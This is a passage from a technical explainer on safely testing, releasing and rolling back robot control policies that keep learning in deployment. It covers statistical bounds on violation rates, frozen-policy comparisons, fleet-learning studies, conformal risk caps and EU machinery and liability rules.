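A combined score can hide even more. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.95 over eight tasks. For four tasks, the figure is the share of successful attempts. For the other four, evaluators gave each step 1 for a success, 0.5 for a minor flaw or a single retry, and 0 for a failure, then averaged the steps. A robot that brews tea perfectly but fails to serve it could score 0.875 on an eight-step task. The combined score is a reasonable measure of progress, but readers can't work out from it how often the robots failed outright or hit something.

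### How much a clean test proves

If the true violation rate is p per attempt, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With no violations, 300 attempts support a claim that the violation rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the 0.1% claim then needs about 4,700 attempts, or somewhat more if the engineer decided to extend the test only after seeing the violation.

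At 240 attempts an hour, the arm needs 12.5 hours to make 3,000 attempts, which is practical. But at a rate of 0.1%, it would make almost six hard contacts a day in continuous service. The engineer should first decide how many events per month would be acceptable, then calculate the rate per attempt from that number. For events that could seriously injure someone, that rate is usually too low for any practical test to confirm.

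The same arithmetic applies to task success. An engineer would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to support Humanoid's target of 99.9%. The phone-packaging policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* failed twice in 120 trials, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 5%.

A strict test also rejects some good policies. If the true rate is 0.02%, a fifth of the target, the arm still has a 45% chance of at least one hard contact in 3,000 attempts. To pass good policies more often, an engineer has to run a longer test that allows a few violations.

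The bound assumes that the attempts are independent and that conditions stay the same. Suppose the arm makes its 3,000 attempts on only ten fillings of the bin, and whether a hard contact occurs depends entirely on how the parts lie. The test then amounts to ten trials, and ten clean trials do not rule out hard contacts with up to 26% of fillings. Refilling the bin more often takes more labour but makes the result much stronger evidence.

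Testing one version after another until one passes also weakens the test. Suppose a team tries 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each version has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 clean attempts, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The team should therefore record every version it tested, including those that failed, and run a fresh test on the version it picks.

### Comparing with a frozen policy

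A robot's results can change while its policy stays the same, for example because its gripper pads wear down, a supplier changes the coating on the parts, or somebody moves a lamp. If the success rate rises over a training run, the policy may have improved, or the task may have become easier.

Humanoid separates the effect of training from other changes by running a frozen policy in about 10% of episodes, which serve only for comparison. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to about 0.75, but the frozen policy's reward rose just as much over the same period, so the training had produced no real improvement. Humanoid says that it measures every gain it reports against a frozen policy running at the same time.

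The engineer should choose the comparison episodes at random. If the frozen policy always ran first thing in the morning, when the bin was full, the comparison would partly measure the effect of a full bin.

Giving the frozen policy 10% of the episodes works well for comparing success rates. If an arm makes 240 attempts an hour, the frozen policy gets 576 attempts a day and the current policy gets 5,184. If both succeed about 75% of the time, chance alone would shift the difference between them by about 2 percentage points, so a gain of 5 points would probably show within a day. Hard contacts are too rare to compare this quickly. If they occur in 0.1% of attempts, the frozen policy would have about four a week, and it would take more than a month to show that the current policy's rate was 50% higher.

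The comparison also can't detect a problem that affects both policies equally. If a smeared lens makes both of them hit the wall twice as often, the difference in their success rates may not change. The engineer therefore also needs a fixed limit on violations that stops the robot regardless of how the two policies compare.

### Two fleets that learned while working

Wang and colleagues let 16 two-armed robots improve a shared policy over four hours of work, or about 60 robot-hours. Four robots restocked grocery shelves, and groups of three brewed tea, made fruit juice, mixed cocktails or packed shoes. The policy had already been trained on 652.5 hours of recorded data, including 187.9 hours in which people deliberately explored ways for the robot to fail.

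During the four hours, each robot uploaded complete attempts labeled as successes or failures. An operator took over when an attempt seemed to need correction, and the operator's movements went into the training data like any others. A central computer trained on roughly equal shares of old and new data and sent out a new policy every 50 training steps. Training changed only the part of the network that generates motion. In a separate eight-hour run, 99% of updates reached the robots within 55 seconds, and each robot loaded the new version between attempts.

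| Policy | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| After training on recorded data | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| After four hours of online learning | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The final policy also finished the long tasks about 24 seconds faster on average than the imitation policy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety, and they report no counts of collisions or excessive forces. Fast delivery of updates helped the robots learn, but it would also have put a bad update on all 16 within about a minute.

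*Learning from Fleet Experience* used up to 96 robots and gave people a smaller role. Operators labelled each attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger, but they supplied no corrections during this stage. In the largest run, which lasted just under eight hours, including an hour for lunch, the robots made 9,834 attempts at packing phones. Average success across the study's five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%.

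Sending out new policies more often didn't always help. In a comparison with 16 robots, the success rate was 80.0% with fleet updates every 1,500 training steps, 86.7% with updates every 500 steps, and 75.0% with updates every 100 steps. The researchers suggest that very frequent updates leave too little experience with each version. With 120 trials per setting, the difference between 86.7% and 80.0% could be chance, but the difference between 86.7% and 75.0% probably isn't.

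The study includes a careful log of equipment faults. In the largest run, 22 robots had a total of 30 faults, such as lost network connections, computers that ran out of memory, and broken joints or sensors. The fleet lost 1.3% of its working time to these faults. The log is good evidence that a large fleet can keep learning while individual robots break down. It doesn't show whether the robots became gentler or rougher, because it records only interruptions to the work, and a robot can make hard contact without stopping work.

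The company Humanoid plans to let its robots keep learning at customers' sites, treating each supervisor intervention as a failure that the policy should learn to avoid. This would supply training data at little extra cost, but it would also make the reward depend on how closely the supervisor watches. A site where nobody is watching would record no failures, as would a site where the robot works well.

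### Why each update needs a full test

Training that fixes one weakness can create another. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a method that imitates human corrections raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.85 but lowered the score for brewing tea from 0.64 to 0.60. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training on data from only eight robots made the policies for assembling a stool and packing phones worse.

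In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger side effect in simulation. They ran π0.5 until it failed, then had a person take over from moments around the start of each failure and finish the task. This produced 2,320 recoveries. They trained one copy of the policy to imitate the recoveries and gave another copy the same number of updates on ordinary demonstrations.

The researchers then restarted both copies from 240 failures that neither had trained on. The copy that had learned from the recoveries completed the task 29.4 percentage points more often than the other copy. But when it started from the normal position, its success rate was 30.0 percentage points lower than the original policy's.

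Mixing demonstrations into the training reduced the loss to 16.5 points when the robot had 1,200 steps to finish. Under the stricter time limit that Li and colleagues had chosen in advance, mixing barely helped, as the loss was 30.9 points with demonstrations and 33.2 without. They treat the results from normal starts as exploratory, and one person supplied all the takeovers. Still, a loss this large is reason enough to test both normal starts and the failures the update was meant to fix after every update.

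Engineers can't return a real bin to exactly the same state, so they have to recreate old failures approximately, for example with a photograph and marks on the bin floor. Some test scenes should stay hidden from the people who train the policy, who will otherwise gradually tune it to the test.

### Releasing in stages and going back

A new policy can first run without controlling the robot. The old policy moves the arm, while the new one receives the same camera images and logs what it would have done. This adds no risk and can reveal gross errors, such as a target outside the bin. It can't show where the new policy's movements would lead, because the old policy determines every state the arm reaches.

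The next stage is to run the update on one arm in a fenced cell, then on a few arms at work, and then on the rest. Suppose an update raises the rate of hard contacts from 0.1% to 1% of attempts, and somebody checks the records every hour. One arm making 240 attempts an hour would have about 2 hard contacts before anyone noticed. Sixteen arms updated together would have about 38.

The engineer should decide in advance what triggers a return to the old policy. At an expected rate of 0.1%, an arm averages 3 hard contacts in 3,000 attempts. If the engineer goes back to the old policy at the seventh contact in those attempts, a new policy with the same rate would be withdrawn about 3% of the time, and one with five times the rate about 99% of the time. A policy with double the rate would stay in service about 61% of the time, so a small increase may reach the whole fleet before anyone notices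 it. Any event that could have injured someone should trigger the return immediately, regardless of the count.

To return to an earlier policy, the engineer has to restore its filter settings, stiffness and playback speed along with its weights, because the old test covered all of them together. The robot should normally change policies between attempts, with nothing in its gripper, but if the new policy is dangerous, the robot should stop before switching. The engineer should also check the data that the bad policy collected, since training the next version on its violations as if they were good work could reproduce the problem.

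Restarting a program can also cause errors. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a remote computer calculated the robots' movements, so a command could arrive after the program that requested it had crashed and restarted. The robot would then have moved based on a situation that no longer existed. To prevent this, the system labelled each request with the run of the program that sent it and discarded replies meant for earlier runs. Each reply also included the version of the policy that produced it, which an investigator would need after an accident.

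The old policy may no longer be as safe as its original test showed, because the parts or the gripper may have changed since then. If the old policy has kept controlling 10% of episodes, as Humanoid's frozen policy does, the engineer has recent evidence of how it behaves.

### Limiting a new policy to a declared risk

Choosing how far a new policy may depart from the old one usually involves guesswork. RL Token, for instance, penalises departures, but the engineer has to pick the size of the penalty. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start from the level of risk the user will accept and use records of the old policy to calculate how far the new one may depart from it.

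Their method caps how much more often the new policy may choose an action than the old policy did:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \propto \min\left(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\right).$$

Here x is the situation, a is the action and β is the cap. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. A very small β gives the old policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

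Suppose the old policy grips the part from above 90% of the time and sideways 10% of the time, while the new one grips from above 30% of the time and sideways 70%. Setting β = 2 caps the sideways grip at 20%, twice the old policy's rate, and leaves the grip from above at 30%. Rescaling these to total 100% gives 60% from above and 40% sideways. If 1% of grips from above and 6% of sideways grips cause a hard contact, the risk of hard contact is 1.5% for the old policy, 4.5% for the new one and 3.0% for the capped one.

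The engineer doesn't know these risks, but has records of the old policy. The method reweights these by importance sampling, so in the example a sideways grip counts four times (0.40/0.10) and a grip from above two-thirds of a time (0.60/0.90). The method then adds one imaginary record with the worst possible outcome and the largest weight, to allow for what the next attempt might bring. With 300 typical records, the estimate comes to

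$$\frac{9 + 4}{300 + 4} \approx 4.3\%.$$

The 9 is the weighted number of hard contacts and the 4 is the imaginary one. A user who accepts 5% could use this cap, but one who accepts 3% would need a smaller β. More records of this kind would bring the estimate closer to the true 3.0% but never below it. The search starts from the most cautious cap and stops before the first one whose estimate exceeds the accepted risk. Picking the least cautious policy that looks safe would instead favour policies whose estimated risk is too low by chance, much like testing 20 versions until one passes.

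Prinster and colleagues prove that the average risk stays below the accepted level, plus a margin that depends on how much β would change if one record were different. The proof assumes that the old policy already meets the limit and that the mix of situations doesn't change. The guarantee covers only the average risk, so the arm could still be much riskier with an unusual part.

The experiments covered answering medical questions, choosing training data and designing sequences that imitate biological molecules. None ran on a robot, although one dataset was a table of robot-arm motion measurements from which the method selected rows. The data-selection tests accepted a risk of 20%, which is far too high for hard contacts. In the sequence task, looser limits above 60% slightly improved the results, probably because the method wasted fewer tests on impossible designs.

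The method would be harder to use on a robot for two reasons. First, the method needs the probability that each policy gives to an action, and Humanoid notes that calculating this exactly is impractical for VLAs like its own. Second, a robot takes many actions per attempt, and each one changes the situation that follows. If a new policy makes each of 50 actions 10% more likely than the old one, the whole sequence becomes about 117 times as likely. A few such sequences could then dominate the estimate, so the cap would have to be very tight.

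### What the law requires when a machine changes

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that has no specific rules for machines that learn. The new regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

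The regulation is strictest about safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change a safety function's settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The manufacturer must make it possible to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. An independent body must assess any self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function.

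That last rule is a reason to keep a robot's safety functions separate from its learned policy. The rule probably covers an arm that relies on a learned monitor to avoid people. If the arm instead works behind a fixed light beam and a fixed stop, a policy that learns to grip probably isn't enough alone to bring it under the rule.

Under the regulation, whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after sale takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine and has to assess it again. A physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan it, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A factory that retrains an arm itself and then needs a new guard could therefore take on these duties. Updates that the manufacturer planned don't count, but its original assessment has to cover them.

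The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers also can't escape liability by showing that a defect came from a later software update they controlled.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to planned changes in high-risk systems. Changes that a system makes as it learns don't require a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply to AI built into products such as machines. A manufacturer should check the current timetable and whether the Act will cover its machine directly.

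### Freezing the policy or letting it learn

The argument for freezing a version is that evidence about it keeps accumulating. An arm that makes 240 attempts an hour makes 40,320 in a week of continuous work. The table shows the 95% upper bound on one arm's violation rate if no violation occurs while a version is in use.

| Time before the next update | Attempts with one version | Upper bound on the violation rate |
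|---|---|---|
| One week | 40,320 | 0.007% |
| One hour | 240 | 1.2% |
| Five minutes | 20 | 14% |

Results from earlier versions still provide some evidence about a similar new one, and *Conformal Policy Control* attempts to calculate how much. But no robot experiment has yet tested that calculation, so an engineer can't rely on it for a release decision.

Freezing a policy also has drawbacks. If the parts or the lighting change, a frozen policy can't adapt and keeps failing in the same way. For example, it may drop parts it used to hold because a new coating makes them slip. Its test results also go out of date, since the bound assumes unchanged conditions. An arm with a frozen policy therefore needs new tests whenever its work changes noticeably, even if its software is the same.

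For most robots, learning in batches is a sensible compromise. The robots collect data with a frozen policy, a copy trains elsewhere, and the copy replaces the old policy only after a full test. A test of 3,000 attempts takes 12.5 hours, so a weekly release would take up about 7% of one arm's time, plus the labour of refilling the bin. A daily release would take up about half, so it would make sense only for a fleet that can spread the testing time and labour across many robots.

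Updating robots in batches rather than rapidly may reduce performance. Wang and colleagues' policy scored 0.88 before online learning and 0.95 after it, but by then it had 60 more robot-hours of data, so the gain doesn't show that rapid updates were necessary. In their tests, another method that collected data in two batches of about 60 robot-hours each reached 0.85, but it used a different training algorithm. Nobody has compared rapid and batched updates with everything else equal, or counted the safety violations under each.

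Continuous learning is easiest to justify where fixed limits make even the worst action harmless, such as for a slow arm sorting soft parts in a fenced cell. A humanoid near people is the hardest case, because a small change in the policy can make it fall while reaching.
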